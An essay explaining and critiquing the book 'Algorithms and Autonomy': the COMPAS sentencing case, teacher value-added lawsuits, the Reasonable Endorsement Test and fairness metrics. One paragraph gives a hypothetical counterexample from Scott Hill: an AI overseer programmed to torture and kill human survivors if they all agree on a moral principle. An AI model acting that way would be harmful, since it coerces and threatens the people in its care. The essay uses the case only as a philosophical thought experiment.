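# "Algorithms and Autonomy" (2021) by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham: its argument and its reception

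## The book, its three court cases and its account of autonomy

*Algorithms and Autonomy* (2021), by Alan Rubel, Clinton Castro and Adam Pham, is a work of applied moral philosophy about automated decision systems. Such a system consists of an algorithm and the people and institutions that use it to make or inform decisions, such as a court that reads a risk score before sentencing. Critics have mostly objected to these systems' bias, inaccuracy or harm. Rubel, Castro and Pham accept much of that criticism but think it is incomplete, because an institution can use such a system to wrong a person without harming them or treating them unfairly. Their thesis is that we cannot understand what is morally at stake in algorithms without understanding how they bear on autonomy, meaning a person's ability to form their own values and act on them, under social conditions that allow it.

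When *Algorithms and Autonomy* came out, Rubel was an associate professor at the University of Wisconsin-Madison, where he split his time between the Information School and a centre for law and society. Castro was an assistant professor of philosophy at Florida International University, and Pham was a postdoctoral instructor in the humanities and social sciences at the California Institute of Technology. Cambridge University Press released the book online, free to read, on 17 May 2021, and the print copies are dated 20 May. According to the acknowledgments, the first versions of chapters 3, 4 and 7 appeared in the three writers' article "Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons" (*Social Theory and Practice*, 2020). Chapter 7 largely reprints another of their articles, "Agency Laundering and Information Technologies" (*Ethical Theory and Moral Practice*, 2019).

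The book has four parts. Part I introduces the court cases and a working account of autonomy. In Part II, Rubel, Castro and Pham argue that because people are autonomous, we owe them systems they could reasonably endorse (chapter 3) and enough information to make sense of their situation and act on it (chapter 4). Part III covers the conditions that make autonomy possible, first freedom and then the state of online information, where they argue that social media companies have some duty to protect what their users come to believe. Part IV is about the responsibilities of autonomous people. Chapter 7 describes agency laundering, which is evading moral responsibility for an outcome by attributing it to another person, group, process or technology, and chapter 8 covers what citizens need to make political authority legitimate.

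### The three polestar cases

Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) call three American lawsuits their polestar cases. They describe each one in *Introduction* and return to them in almost every chapter.

In February 2013, Michael Vang fired a shotgun twice from a stolen car into a house in La Crosse, Wisconsin. Eric Loomis was with him when the car crashed soon afterwards. Prosecutors said Loomis had driven the car during the shooting, but he said he had joined Vang only afterwards. He pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, attempting to flee an officer and operating the car without its owner's consent. The prosecution dropped the more serious charges but had them "read in", so the judge could consider them at sentencing.

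The judge also had a report from COMPAS, a proprietary tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending. It uses information from the defendant's criminal file and an interview, including earlier arrests, age at first arrest, employment, housing, drug use and criminal associates. The report shows the risks of reoffending before trial, reoffending in general and reoffending violently as three bars on a scale of one to ten. Loomis scored high on all three. The presentence report included a warning that such scores should not determine how severe a sentence is or whether an offender goes to prison. The judge nevertheless listed the risk tools among his reasons for ruling out probation, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record under supervision.

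*Algorithms and Autonomy* misstates Loomis's sentence as two consecutive prison terms totalling sixteen and a half years. The Wisconsin Supreme Court's decision in *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016) lists terms of four and seven years, for a total of eleven, with six in confinement and five under supervision. The maximum for the two charges was seventeen and a half years. The error does not affect the book's argument, but it makes the case look harsher than it was.

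Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing, arguing that the use of COMPAS had violated his right to due process in three ways. He said he could not check the tool's accuracy because its developer, Northpointe, treated the method as a trade secret. He also objected that his scores were based on data about groups, when he had a right to an individual sentence, and that the tool took his sex into account. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected all three claims. It held that Loomis could not see how the tool weighted its factors, but could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and argue that the scores were wrong. It accepted group data as one factor among several. It also reasoned that using sex made the predictions more accurate, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on it.

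Approval came with conditions. A judge may not use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severely to punish, nor treat them as the deciding factor on whether the offender can live safely in the community. The judge must also give independent reasons for the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written cautions: that the method is secret, that the scores identify high-risk groups and not high-risk individuals, that some studies have raised questions about racial disparities, that nobody had yet validated the tool on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers did not develop it for sentencing. In a concurring opinion Justice Shirley Abrahamson admitted that the court's own lack of understanding of COMPAS had been "a significant problem". The justices had asked both sides how it worked and got few answers. (Justice Ann Walsh Bradley wrote the main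 opinion. Rubel thanks her in the acknowledgments as a mentor and adds that this does not affect the book's analysis.)

The other two cases concern value-added models, which are meant to isolate a teacher's contribution to pupils' test scores. Typically, a regression predicts each pupil's score from background variables, including earlier test results, and has a term for each teacher who taught that pupil. The estimated size of that term is the teacher's score, so a teacher whose pupils do better than predicted scores well.

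Tennessee passed a law in 2010 that made measures of this kind a substantial part of every public school teacher's evaluation. A private company owns the state's model, TVAAS, and has not disclosed the exact method. TVAAS projects how pupils will do on a standardised test, compares the projection with the result, and turns the difference into a rating from 1 to 5. But the tests cover only a few subjects, and by the plaintiffs' estimate more than half of the state's teachers taught something else. For most of these teachers, the State Board of Education used a school-wide score, which is the same for every teacher in a school and reflects how all its pupils did in the tested subjects.

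Theresa Wagner, who taught physical education in Nashville, and Jennifer Braeuner, who taught art in Anderson County, had top overall ratings of 5 for two years running. In 2013–14, the school-wide score at each teacher's school fell from 5 to 1. Observers still rated their teaching highly, but their overall ratings dropped to 3. Wagner lost a performance bonus, which had been $2,000 in one earlier year and $1,000 in another, and Braeuner became ineligible for tenure. They and three teachers' associations sued in *Wagner v. Haslam*, and in June 2015 Judge Aleta Trauger of the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee ruled against them.

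Trauger took the facts as the teachers alleged them and applied the rational basis test, the most lenient standard in American constitutional law. A policy passes if anyone can conceive of a rational link between it and a legitimate aim of government, even if the policy is unwise or does not work. She found several such links, noting that good physical education might make pupils healthier and more attentive in exams, and that firms often reward staff for collective results. She suggested that rating teachers by the results of Nashville's baseball team would fail the test. She also called the school-wide score a crude measure and thought it "very unfair" to keep using it where an individual alternative existed. The claims against Anderson County's school board survived because the board had not joined the motions to dismiss.

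The plaintiffs criticized value-added models in general, citing a study in which a teacher's ranking one year predicted only 4% to 16% of the variation in the next year's ranking. But they did not ask the US District Court for the Middle District of Tennessee to strike down individual scores for teachers of tested subjects, so the court did not rule in *Wagner* on the models in their intended use.

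Houston Schools concerned the use of such scores to remove teachers. In 2012 the Houston Independent School District adopted EVAAS, a similar proprietary model from the same company, SAS, and aimed to "exit" 85% of the teachers it rated ineffective. Rubel and colleagues report that between 20% and 25% of those teachers left in each of the first three years, and that the court found the scores were the sole basis for removing them. Because the model was secret, teachers had no meaningful way to check that their scores were right. The district also refused to correct known errors. The model estimates each teacher's score in relation to all the others, so correcting one meant paying for a new analysis of the whole district, which could change everyone else's report. According to Rubel and colleagues, the district won on substantive due process, again under the rational basis test, but the court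 found that it had infringed the teachers' right to procedural due process.

### The puzzle in *Loomis*

The authors ask a moral question, which legal permission does little to settle. They think Wisconsin wronged Loomis but find it surprisingly hard to say how. Harm does not easily explain the wrong, because he plausibly received exactly the sentence he would have had without COMPAS. Racial bias does not explain it either, because Loomis is White and the tool appears to disadvantage Black defendants. He was also not treated differently from similar defendants, and nobody manipulated him.

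The claim that Loomis suffered no harm rests mainly on the judge's own word. The judge said at a later hearing that the sentence "would have been exactly the same" without the risk scores, and Loomis's lawyer conceded that he would not have challenged it had COMPAS never come up. But at the original sentencing the judge had cited the tools as a reason against probation, and people can't reliably say what would have changed their minds. Bias is not entirely ruled out either, because Loomis objected to the use of his sex, an objection the authors leave aside when they set up the puzzle. These doubts don't defeat their argument, because it requires only that a court could use COMPAS on someone, leave the sentence unchanged and still do wrong, and *Loomis* is a believable example.

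The teachers' case presents the opposite difficulty. Some teachers clearly suffered harm, but so does anyone who loses a bonus or a job, often without being wronged. Rubel, Castro and Pham appeal to autonomy to distinguish the wrongful losses from the rest.

### What the authors mean by autonomy

In the second chapter, *Autonomy, Agency, and Responsibility*, Rubel, Castro and Pham (2021) begin with ways people can lose autonomy. An employee might work unpaid hours because the boss threatens dismissal, or lies that the company will otherwise fail. The employee prefers to do the work, but the choice is not autonomous. Autonomy can also be lost without threats or lies. If the boss keeps promoting others, the employee may gradually decide that management jobs were never attractive, because the preference has adapted to the opportunities available. Doing what one wants is therefore not enough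 for autonomy, and philosophers disagree about what else it requires.

One group of theories bases autonomy on a person's psychology, and Rubel, Castro and Pham take John Christman as its representative. Christman sets two conditions, competence and authenticity. Competent people can form intentions that serve their basic values, act effectively on those intentions, and reflect critically on the values. Their values are authentic if they would not feel alienated from them after reflecting at length, in varied circumstances, and with an eye to how they came to hold them. Neither condition restricts the content of the values, so someone can autonomously choose a life of obedience.

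Marina Oshana denies that meeting Christman's conditions is enough for autonomy. Her example is the "angel of the house", a woman who has thought about her values, freely embraces a subservient marriage and finds it wholly satisfying, yet has no say over money or major decisions and no means of changing her situation. She meets Christman's conditions, but Oshana thinks she does not govern herself, because others have power over how she lives. Oshana therefore requires substantive independence: a basic level of security, enough money not to be under someone else's control, freedom to differ from the powerful without reprisal, and a range of options worth having. Rubel, Castro and Pham illustrate this requirement with New York's stop-and-frisk programme. Police made more than 4.4 million stops between 2004 and 2012, about half of them with a frisk, and 98.5% of the frisks turned up no weapon.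 A single stop takes only a few minutes, but living where the police can stop you more or less at whim, as Black and Hispanic residents in particular did, undermines your substantive independence.

Rubel and colleagues call their view ecumenical and draw on both camps, holding that full autonomy requires both Christman's kind of independence and Oshana's. They combine the two because they want to identify wrongs, and the two theories tend to identify the same wrongs even when they explain them differently. For example, Oshana and Christman would both conclude that someone has wronged a woman raised to accept her own subordination. For Oshana, she lacks autonomy because of her social position. For Christman, she lacks it because she would probably feel alienated from her values if she saw how she had acquired them.

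Rubel, Castro and Pham treat authenticity as evidence of autonomy, but as neither necessary nor sufficient for it. If people would disown their values on reflection, that is a reason to suspect that something has interfered with their self-government, though other facts could outweigh it.

The breadth of this account limits what it can show. It lists what matters for autonomy without specifying how much of each is enough, and it does not by itself establish that what happened in the polestar cases was wrong. Rubel, Castro and Pham grant that teacher-evaluation and risk-assessment systems do not directly limit choice by deception, coercion or manipulation, and do not obviously undermine substantive independence. To move from claims about autonomy to a claim of wrongdoing, they need a further principle, the Reasonable Endorsement Test of chapter 3. Under this test, an act is permissible only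 if it is allowed by principles that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse.

### The limits the authors set

The authors recognise values other than autonomy, and they offer no overall verdict on risk assessment or any other technology. They do not defend autonomy against people who reject it as a foundation, such as consequentialists, who judge acts by their results. They say the book will probably not persuade readers who do not assume that autonomy matters. They do answer feminist critics who have attacked the ideal of a self-made individual without ties, agreeing that no such individual exists but arguing that a sound account of autonomy must include relationships and care.

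In chapter 9, Rubel, Castro and Pham consider the objection that COMPAS may still be better than an unaided judge, who has biases of their own and is harder to audit. They answer that beating the old method does not make a system justifiable, because the alternatives include better algorithms and lower-stakes uses. Their example is software that picked out high-risk patients for extra care, which they think was probably better than nothing for both Black and White patients but still morally defective. The software tracked past spending, and hospitals and insurers had spent less on Black patients than on equally ill White patients. As a result, a 2019 study by Obermeyer and colleagues found, the Black patients it flagged were sicker than the White patients it flagged. The researchers then built a version around patients' actual health conditions that worked about equally well for both groups.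 This is a good reply where someone can build the better version, but it is less helpful to a court whose only options today are COMPAS and the judge's intuition.

Another objection is that the real injustice may lie elsewhere: in *Loomis*, in a system that pushes defendants into plea deals, and for teachers, in how states fund schools. Rubel, Castro and Pham reply that risk scores and teacher ratings are part of how those larger systems work, so it makes sense to criticize both. They also expect some of the technologies they discuss to change or disappear, so they base their argument on the value of autonomy and use the technologies as case studies.

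## The test of what people could reasonably endorse

Rubel, Castro and Pham derive the Reasonable Endorsement Test in their third chapter, *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, where they first argue that autonomy is valuable and then work out what respecting it requires.

Rubel, Castro and Pham offer two arguments for the value of autonomy. The first, from the contemporary Kantian Christine Korsgaard, starts from the fact that people decide for themselves what matters. If someone thinks their decisions make things worth pursuing, they are treating their capacity to decide as a source of value. Other people have the same capacity, so consistency requires valuing it in them too. An egoist might object that they value their own capacity only because it is theirs. The second argument, from John Stuart Mill, avoids this problem. Mill argues that people usually know best how to advance what they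 care about, and that being able to do so is an important part of living well. Anyone with a reason to promote well-being therefore has a reason to respect autonomy. Mill was a utilitarian, so consequentialists can accept this argument too.

Rubel, Castro and Pham begin their account of respect with Kant's rule that we must always treat people as ends and never merely as means. The rule is vague, so they use Derek Parfit's work to sharpen it. Under Parfit's Consent Principle, it is wrong to treat people in ways to which they could not rationally consent. Parfit also revises the Golden Rule: we should imagine living the life of every person our act affects, with that person's relevant characteristics, and treat them all only in ways we would then be rationally willing to accept. Rubel, Castro and Pham take two ideas from these principles. The first is that a person's own values constrain what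 others may do to them. This explains why deception is wrong, since it bypasses a person's ability to decide for their own reasons, and why paternalism is an affront, since it replaces their judgement with someone else's. The second is that nobody can claim more in the name of autonomy than is compatible with other people's reasonable interests.

John Rawls and T. M. Scanlon turn that limit into a theory of cooperation. Rawls imagines people choosing the basic structure of their society without knowing what place they will have in it. They must be rational, with aims and the ability to reason about how to achieve them. They must also be reasonable, which means they will keep to fair terms if others do. Scanlon is concerned with everyday conduct, and the people he imagines know who they are. He holds that an act is wrong if it breaks principles that nobody could reasonably reject as a basis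 for general agreement.

Rubel, Castro and Pham think these views overlap enough to support a single principle, the Reasonable Endorsement Test. An action is morally permissible only if principles "that each person subject to it could reasonably endorse" would allow it. People can endorse a principle because it fits their own values or because they see it as a fair term of social cooperation. A teacher who dislikes being evaluated, for example, could still endorse evaluation because a fair school system has to find out who cannot teach. Rubel, Castro and Pham expect rival principles to lead to the same conclusions in the cases they discuss, and they ask anyone who prefers another principle to show that it explains those cases better.

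### Endorsing and rejecting

Scanlon defines right and wrong by what people could reasonably reject, rather than by what they could accept. In *Contractualism*, Jussi Suikkanen gives two reasons for this choice. People disagree so much about morality that there may be no principles everyone would accept. Some self-sacrificing people would also accept principles that are terrible for them because others benefit, but their acceptance should not make it permissible to treat them terribly. Scanlon's wording instead requires comparing burdens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractualism*, a burden on one person is not enough for them to reject a principle. If every alternative puts a heavier burden on someone else, a reasonable person withdraws the objection.

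The authors say that "could reasonably endorse" plays a similar role to Scanlon's "could not reasonably reject", but the two phrases are not equivalent. It can be reasonable to endorse a principle and also reasonable to reject it, just as it can be reasonable either to accept or to decline a job offer. A teacher might be so devoted to her pupils that she would accept a one-in-ten chance of unfair dismissal to rid the school of a few bad colleagues. If her attitude is reasonable, and every other teacher could reasonably share it, the scheme passes the Reasonable Endorsement Test, but it fails Scanlon's test if even one teacher could reasonably reject it. Read literally, the book's test is therefore easier to pass, but the authors do not apply it literally. They argue that teachers "should be loath to endorse" a flawed scoring system and conclude that teachers could not reasonably endorse it.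 Since a reason to be loath to endorse a system is a reason to reject it, this argument fits Scanlon's wording better than their own.

### Four criteria and a school system

To show when people could endorse an algorithm, Rubel, Castro and Pham use IMPACT, a system for scoring public school teachers in Washington, DC. They date it to 2007, but the city introduced it in 2009, according to *Incentives, Selection, and Teacher Performance*, a research summary from the National Bureau of Economic Research. The district fired teachers who scored in roughly the bottom 2% in 2010 and roughly the bottom 5% in 2011. A value-added model supplied a large part of a teacher's score. Alyson Perschke, who taught fourth grade, did so well in classroom observations that her evaluators asked to film her as an example to others, but her value-added score that year pulled her overall rating down to average.

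The district had a respectable case for IMPACT, since measuring performance leaves less room for favouritism. Rubel, Castro and Pham also grant that IMPACT's errors might have been spread evenly among teachers. They use four criteria to explain what was wrong with it: reliability, responsibility, stakes and relative burden.

Rubel, Castro and Pham use "reliability" to mean consistent accuracy, which is closer to what statisticians call validity. Teachers already care about their pupils' learning, so they can endorse a system that accurately identifies good and bad teaching. The authors doubt that IMPACT did this. When it began, 88% of students in the city's poorest ward came from low-income families, compared with nearly a quarter in the richest. Hunger, illness or homelessness can lower a pupil's test score whatever the teacher does. The authors also cite the American Statistical Association's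 finding that most studies attribute about 1% to 14% of the variability in test scores to teachers (Education Week, 2014).

That figure is weaker evidence than it looks. It measures how much of the difference between pupils' scores comes from differences between teachers. If every teacher in a city were equally excellent, the figure would be zero, even though pupils were learning a great deal from them. The association warned against reading the figure as proof that teachers have little effect. Diane Ravitch (2014) quoted the warning in her blog post *Breaking News American Statistical Association Issues Caution on Use of VAM*. A model might also measure a small effect accurately.

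Rubel, Castro and Pham are also too quick to argue that the models cannot separate teaching from poverty because they use only test scores. According to the American Statistical Association's *ASA Statement on Using Value-Added Models for Educational Assessment* (2014), the models are meant to account for differences in students' backgrounds, though they may not succeed. The association also warns, as Rubel, Castro and Pham note, that the scores have large standard errors even with several years of data, which makes rankings of teachers unstable. That is better evidence against using the models to pick out the bottom 2%.

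Responsibility is a separate problem. Suppose a system measured pupils' learning perfectly, and two teachers scored badly, one because she set the wrong work and the other because her classroom had no air conditioning. The second teacher would still have a fair complaint, even if she could have repaired the air conditioning herself, because it isn't reasonable to ask that of a teacher. Rubel, Castro and Pham admit that they have no general account of what is reasonable to ask. They also accept that teachers could endorse losing their jobs because the local population had shrunk, even though that is nobody's fault. The difference seems to be that a school with fewer pupils has reason to employ fewer teachers, whereas a hot classroom doesn't justify replacing its teacher.

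Rubel, Castro and Pham call stakes perhaps the most important criterion. Teachers might accept a good deal of inaccuracy in value-added scores if a school shared them privately as feedback, but IMPACT could end a career. The statistical association also saw some value in using the models for feedback. According to Education Week, it said they can show teachers how their pupils did compared with pupils who had similar earlier scores.

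Relative burden is how much more a system burdens one group than others. Every system favours someone, as a music recommender favours some artists, so the authors object to an uneven burden only in certain cases. The burden may be arbitrary, as when a test marks down English teachers for no reason. It may follow a distinction that we cannot justify, as when male kindergarten teachers score lower because small children respond less well to men. Or it may add to a disadvantage that a group already has. The authors think it plausible that IMPACT added to such a disadvantage, since a critic had argued that it fell hardest on teachers in the poorest wards, where minority teachers tend to work. They give no figures for the difference.

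Rubel, Castro and Pham describe the four criteria as necessary but not sufficient for permissibility. A system might meet all four and still be unacceptable, for example because nobody can find out how it works. But the criteria can't each be necessary, because by the authors' account teachers could endorse an unreliable system if little depended on it. In *Algorithms, Agency, and Respect for Persons* (2020), they used only three criteria, leaving out relative burden, and held that failing any one of them made the use of an algorithm morally problematic. The book makes the more cautious claim that each criterion is relevant. It makes more sense to consider the criteria together, with the stakes determining how much the others matter. The book offers no method for combining them. That hardly matters for IMPACT, which does badly on all four, but it leaves unclear whether a fairly accurate system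 with moderate consequences would be permissible.

Pupils have interests here too, and there is some evidence that IMPACT served them. The economists Thomas Dee and James Wyckoff found that the threat of dismissal led more low-performing teachers to leave and improved the performance of those who stayed, according to the NBER summary. The What Works Clearinghouse (2014), which reviews education research for the US government, judged that their working paper did not meet its standards because it lacked the information needed to check that the teachers it compared had been similar to begin with. The benefits are therefore unproven, but if they were real, they would count in IMPACT's favour as a fair term of cooperation. However, the Reasonable Endorsement Test covers only people "subject to" an action, and it is unclear whether that includes the pupils affected by the district's choice of teachers.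 Scanlon's test would plainly take their complaints into account.

### The polestar cases

The teachers' lawsuits are straightforward cases under this approach. Wagner and Braeuner were scored on subjects they did not teach, so their scores did not measure their work or anything else they were responsible for. A bonus and a chance of tenure depended on those scores. In Houston, a typing mistake or a glitch in the code could lead to teachers losing their jobs, and the district would not correct the error.

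The evidence on relative burden is weaker. A 2015 study found that TVAAS rated Tennessee's maths teachers as more effective than its English teachers. Rubel, Castro and Pham suspect the model is biased, but the maths teachers may simply have been better. For Houston they borrow an analysis from Ohio, where value-added scores in 2011–12 were two and a half times higher on average in districts with median family incomes above $35,000 than in poorer ones. That gap could reflect bias or better teaching, and the data come from another state. There are grounds for a moral complaint in both lawsuits even without this evidence.

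The case of COMPAS is less clear. Researchers connected with its developer reported that it was accurate in about 68% of cases, which Rubel, Castro and Pham call moderately reliable. They put more weight on responsibility. The COMPAS questionnaire covers things defendants are not responsible for, including how old they were when their parents separated, whether adoptive or foster parents raised them, whether a parent or sibling has ever been arrested or jailed, and whether a parent had a drug or alcohol problem. Defendants have some control over their housing and employment, but the authors do not think a court should hold them responsible for these in sentencing. The stakes are also high, since prison is the harshest punishment Wisconsin has. A defendant could more plausibly endorse COMPAS for deciding who needs drug treatment or closer supervision, the use its developer intended.

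This argument still allows a sentence to depend partly on things the defendant isn't responsible for. Luck partly determines whether the police catch someone, and courts may care about deterrence. Rubel, Castro and Pham claim only that a system becomes harder to accept as more such factors enter. But a list of questions doesn't show how much each answer affected Loomis's three risk scores, and he had no good way to find out because the method is secret.

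### Whose complaint counts for Loomis?

Rubel, Castro and Pham also argue that COMPAS puts a greater burden on Black defendants than on White ones, so at least some defendants could not reasonably endorse it. They grant that Loomis, who is White, has no such complaint. But under the test, *each* person subject to an action must be able to endorse the principles behind it. This raises the question of whether the court wronged Loomis because other defendants could not endorse COMPAS.

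Whose complaints count depends on which action is being judged. If it is the use of COMPAS to sentence Loomis, he is the only person subject to it, and other defendants' complaints do not matter. If it is Wisconsin's practice of using COMPAS, every defendant with a score is subject to it, and one justified complaint is enough to condemn it. Rubel, Castro and Pham do not separate the two. On the wider reading, the court took part in an impermissible practice, but it does not follow that the practice wronged Loomis. Similarly, a restaurant that turns away Black customers acts wrongly, but it does not wrong the White customers it serves. They can object that the policy is unfair, and the book allows for such judgements, but they would be objecting on other people's behalf.

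So under the test, Loomis's own complaint has to rest on responsibility and stakes, supported by COMPAS's middling reliability. His objection to the use of his sex also belongs here. The authors agree with the Wisconsin Supreme Court that including sex made the predictions more accurate, and they do not think it burdened him unfairly as a man. But they add in a note that people are not responsible for their sex, and that whether it should be allowed to affect a sentence depends on one's theory of punishment.

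This is probably enough for a complaint, provided that "stakes" refers to the importance of the judge's decision. If it refers to the difference the scores made, the stakes may have been nil, because Rubel and colleagues think it plausible that Loomis would have received the same sentence without them. Contractualists have a reason to prefer the first meaning, because they allow complaints about more than losses of well-being. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of two rules that distribute the same burden, one by race and the other at random. People can object to the racial rule because of what it implies about their standing. Loomis could similarly object to a judge's counting his family background against him, even if doing so added nothing to his sentence.

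### Hill's alternative

The philosopher Scott Hill thinks Rubel, Castro and Pham are right about these cases but do not need autonomy to explain them. In "Algorithm Evaluation Without Autonomy", published online by *AI and Ethics* in 2024, Hill first offers a counterexample to the Reasonable Endorsement Test. After a nuclear war, an AI overseer looks after the few surviving humans. It treats them well, but it is programmed to value moral disagreement and will torture and kill them if they ever all agree on a moral principle. Surely it is permissible for one survivor to hug another. Yet according to Hill, there is no principle permitting hugs that everyone could reasonably endorse, because if they all endorsed one, the result would be catastrophic.

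Rubel, Castro and Pham do not seem to have replied in print, but the example has an obvious weakness. The test depends on what each person could endorse and doesn't require anyone to actually endorse anything. Each survivor could endorse a principle permitting hugs, even though they couldn't all safely endorse it at once, just as any passenger in a small boat can stand up even though the boat would capsize if they all did.

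Hill might answer that moral principles are meant to be shared, so we should imagine everyone adopting them together. Suikkanen explains that Scanlon does roughly this, comparing the lives people would lead under different sets of principles. But the overseer's threat is a reason not to hold a certain view about hugs, not an objection to hugging. Similarly, someone offered a million dollars to believe that the earth is flat has a reason to want the belief but no evidence for it. In the book's sense, people reasonably endorse a principle when they find it consistent with their values or fair as a term of cooperation, and the threat changes neither. Hill does not rely heavily on the example, and allows that a test can fail in bizarre circumstances and still work well in ordinary ones, as general relativity works for planets but not for very small objects.

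Hill's other claim is harder to answer. When the authors discuss real systems, their conclusions rest entirely on the four criteria, which other moral theories can use just as well. A consequentialist can object that unreliable scores lead to bad results when the stakes are high. A virtue ethicist, who judges acts by the character they express or cultivate, can object that a just official would not rely on such scores. Contractualists have long faced a general version of this charge: if people can reject a principle because it permits some harm, the harm alone seems enough to explain the wrong. Suikkanen's *Contractualist Replies to the Redundancy Objections* (2005) defends Scanlon against it. A common reply is that contractualism is needed to get from people's competing objections to a verdict on what to do.

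An example from Scanlon illustrates this reply. Jones is getting painful electric shocks in a television transmitter room, and rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast of a World Cup final for fifteen minutes. A classical utilitarian would add up the pleasure of millions of viewers and leave him there. A contractualist would compare Jones's complaint with that of each single viewer and rescue him. IMPACT could present a similar choice if a few good teachers wrongly lost their careers while thousands of pupils each learned slightly more. Consequentialists and contractualists both care about reliability and stakes, but they might still disagree about whether to keep the system. But Hill is right that Rubel, Castro and Pham's theory adds little when a system does badly on every criterion.

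*Loomis* is a harder case for Hill. Hill argues that consequentialists can condemn COMPAS for its bad consequences, but wrongly says that the court gave Loomis the maximum sentence. The sentence was well short of the maximum, and the judge said the scores had made no difference. A consequentialist could still object that, over many cases, courts using COMPAS will imprison some people needlessly. But that objection doesn't explain what Loomis himself has to complain about.

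A consequentialist could also count disrespect as bad in itself. Rubel and colleagues allowed for this in 2020, when they granted that the wrongs they describe are harms if "harm" includes damage to a person's moral interests. But the consequentialist would then have to explain what counts as disrespect, and that explanation would again involve autonomy. Virtue ethicists can account for the wrong more easily, by saying that a judge who relies on a secret tool for a purpose its developer warned against acts carelessly, whatever the sentence.

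Hill suggests replacing the Reasonable Endorsement Test with a Convergence Test, under which using an algorithm is impermissible if it is impermissible according to common sense and every plausible moral theory. This is attractive in practice because a school board whose members hold different moral views could apply the test without first settling which theory is right. But the test gives no answer where plausible theories disagree, which is where an institution most needs guidance. Theories might disagree about IMPACT if pupils benefited, or about *Loomis* if the sentence was unaffected.

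The Convergence Test also depends heavily on which theories count as plausible. Parfit argued that the best versions of Kantian ethics, contractualism and rule consequentialism coincide, but he had to revise Scanlon's theory to get that result. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that people drawn to contractualism for its differences from utilitarianism are likely to see the revision as giving up its core commitments. Agreement among theories is evidence that a system is wrong, but it does not explain why. A school board that learned its scoring system was wrong according to every theory would still have to work out what to change, and the four criteria would be more useful for that than the Convergence Test.

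## The book in the debate on algorithmic fairness, and its reviews

Rubel, Castro and Pham use four criteria to decide what people could reasonably endorse. One of these, relative burden, brings their argument closest to the large literature on algorithmic fairness. They explain relative burden through the best-known dispute in that literature, over COMPAS.

### The dispute over COMPAS

In May 2016 ProPublica, an American news organisation, reported that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. According to *What Can Agents Reasonably Endorse?*, ProPublica found that the tool wrongly identified Black defendants as high risk twice as often as White defendants. Northpointe, the developer, replied in a technical report that COMPAS was unbiased, because Black and White defendants in the same risk category reoffended at the same rate.

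Northpointe and ProPublica used different standards of fairness. Northpointe used calibration, which requires that people with the same risk score reoffend at the same rate regardless of group. If a tool is calibrated, knowing a defendant's race does not help predict whether they will reoffend once their score is known. ProPublica used classification parity, which requires equal error rates across groups. Both seem like basic requirements, but a tool can meet one without meeting the other.

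The two standards are easy to confuse, and Rubel, Castro and Pham seem to confuse them in a footnote. They write that ProPublica found White defendants with a low-risk label more likely to reoffend than Black defendants with a similar label. If ProPublica had found that, COMPAS would have failed Northpointe's standard too, and Northpointe would have had no defence. The main text of the chapter describes the dispute correctly.

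### SIMPLE COMPAS

To show that a tool can meet one standard and fail another, the authors invent one called SIMPLE COMPAS, with numbers that loosely follow ProPublica's analysis. It sorts 300 Black and 150 White defendants into a high-risk and a low-risk group. For both races, 80% of the high-risk group and 20% of the low-risk group reoffend.

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
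| High risk, reoffend | 160 | 40 |
| High risk, do not reoffend | 40 | 10 |
| Low risk, reoffend | 20 | 20 |
| Low risk, do not reoffend | 80 | 80 |
| Total | 300 | 150 |

SIMPLE COMPAS is calibrated, because a high-risk label means a four-in-five chance of reoffending for everyone who has one. But 40 of the 300 Black defendants (13.3%) have that label and do not reoffend, compared with 10 of the 150 White defendants (6.7%). Black defendants are therefore twice as likely to be false positives, meaning people the tool wrongly labels high risk. (The authors describe the low-risk group as overwhelmingly White, but the numbers in their calculations make it half Black. The argument doesn't depend on this.)

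The authors count false positives as a share of all defendants. The usual false-positive rate counts them as a share of defendants who do not reoffend, since only they can suffer this error. The gap is wider on that measure, at 40 of 120 Black defendants who do not reoffend (33%) against 10 of 90 White defendants (11%). The opposite error favours White defendants. The tool labels as low-risk 20 of the 60 White defendants who reoffend (33%), but only 20 of the 180 Black defendants who reoffend (11%).

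Across both kinds of error combined, SIMPLE COMPAS misclassifies 60 of 300 Black defendants and 30 of 150 White defendants, or 20% of each group. Rubel, Castro and Pham define classification parity as equal classification error across groups. SIMPLE COMPAS would satisfy that definition if it is read literally, so their objection must be to the kind of error. Black defendants who won't reoffend are more likely than their White counterparts to get a label that could deprive them of their freedom, while White defendants who will reoffend are more likely than their Black counterparts to avoid it.

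The conflict is not an accident of these numbers. Let *p* be the share of a group that reoffends, *v* the share of its high-risk members who reoffend, and *m* the share of its reoffenders whom the tool misses. Counting people gives this formula:

false-positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − *v*)/*v* × (1 − *m*)

In SIMPLE COMPAS, *p* is 60% for Black defendants and 40% for White defendants. If a tool has the same *v* and the same *m* for both groups but *p* differs, its false-positive rates must also differ, unless it produces no false positives or misses every reoffender. Careful design cannot avoid this while prediction is imperfect and the groups' recorded rates of reoffending differ.

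A court could still equalize the false-positive rates by treating the groups differently. Suppose it knew only the defendants' race and risk label, and moved 25 low-risk White defendants into the high-risk group. On average, 20 of them would not have reoffended, so White false positives would rise to 30 of 90, the same 33% as for Black defendants. But now only 60% of high-risk White defendants would reoffend, against 80% of high-risk Black defendants, and the court would be treating 25 people more harshly because they are White. Sam Corbett-Davies and Sharad Goel, whose paper "The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness" the book relies on, object to classification parity for this reason. They argue that where risk really differs between groups, equal error rates often require misclassifying people on purpose, which may harm members of every group.

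### EVEN COMPAS

Rubel, Castro and Pham want to show that SIMPLE COMPAS is objectionable because of relative burden, not reliability, responsibility or stakes. They describe a setting in which Black and White citizens use illegal drugs at similar rates, but the police stop and search Black citizens more often, so more of them face drug charges. The tool doesn't use race as an input, but its predictions reflect this difference. In this setting, the penalties are sensible, the tool predicts arrests well, and most of the people it labels high risk have broken the law. They conclude that reliability, responsibility and stakes give no grounds for complaint.

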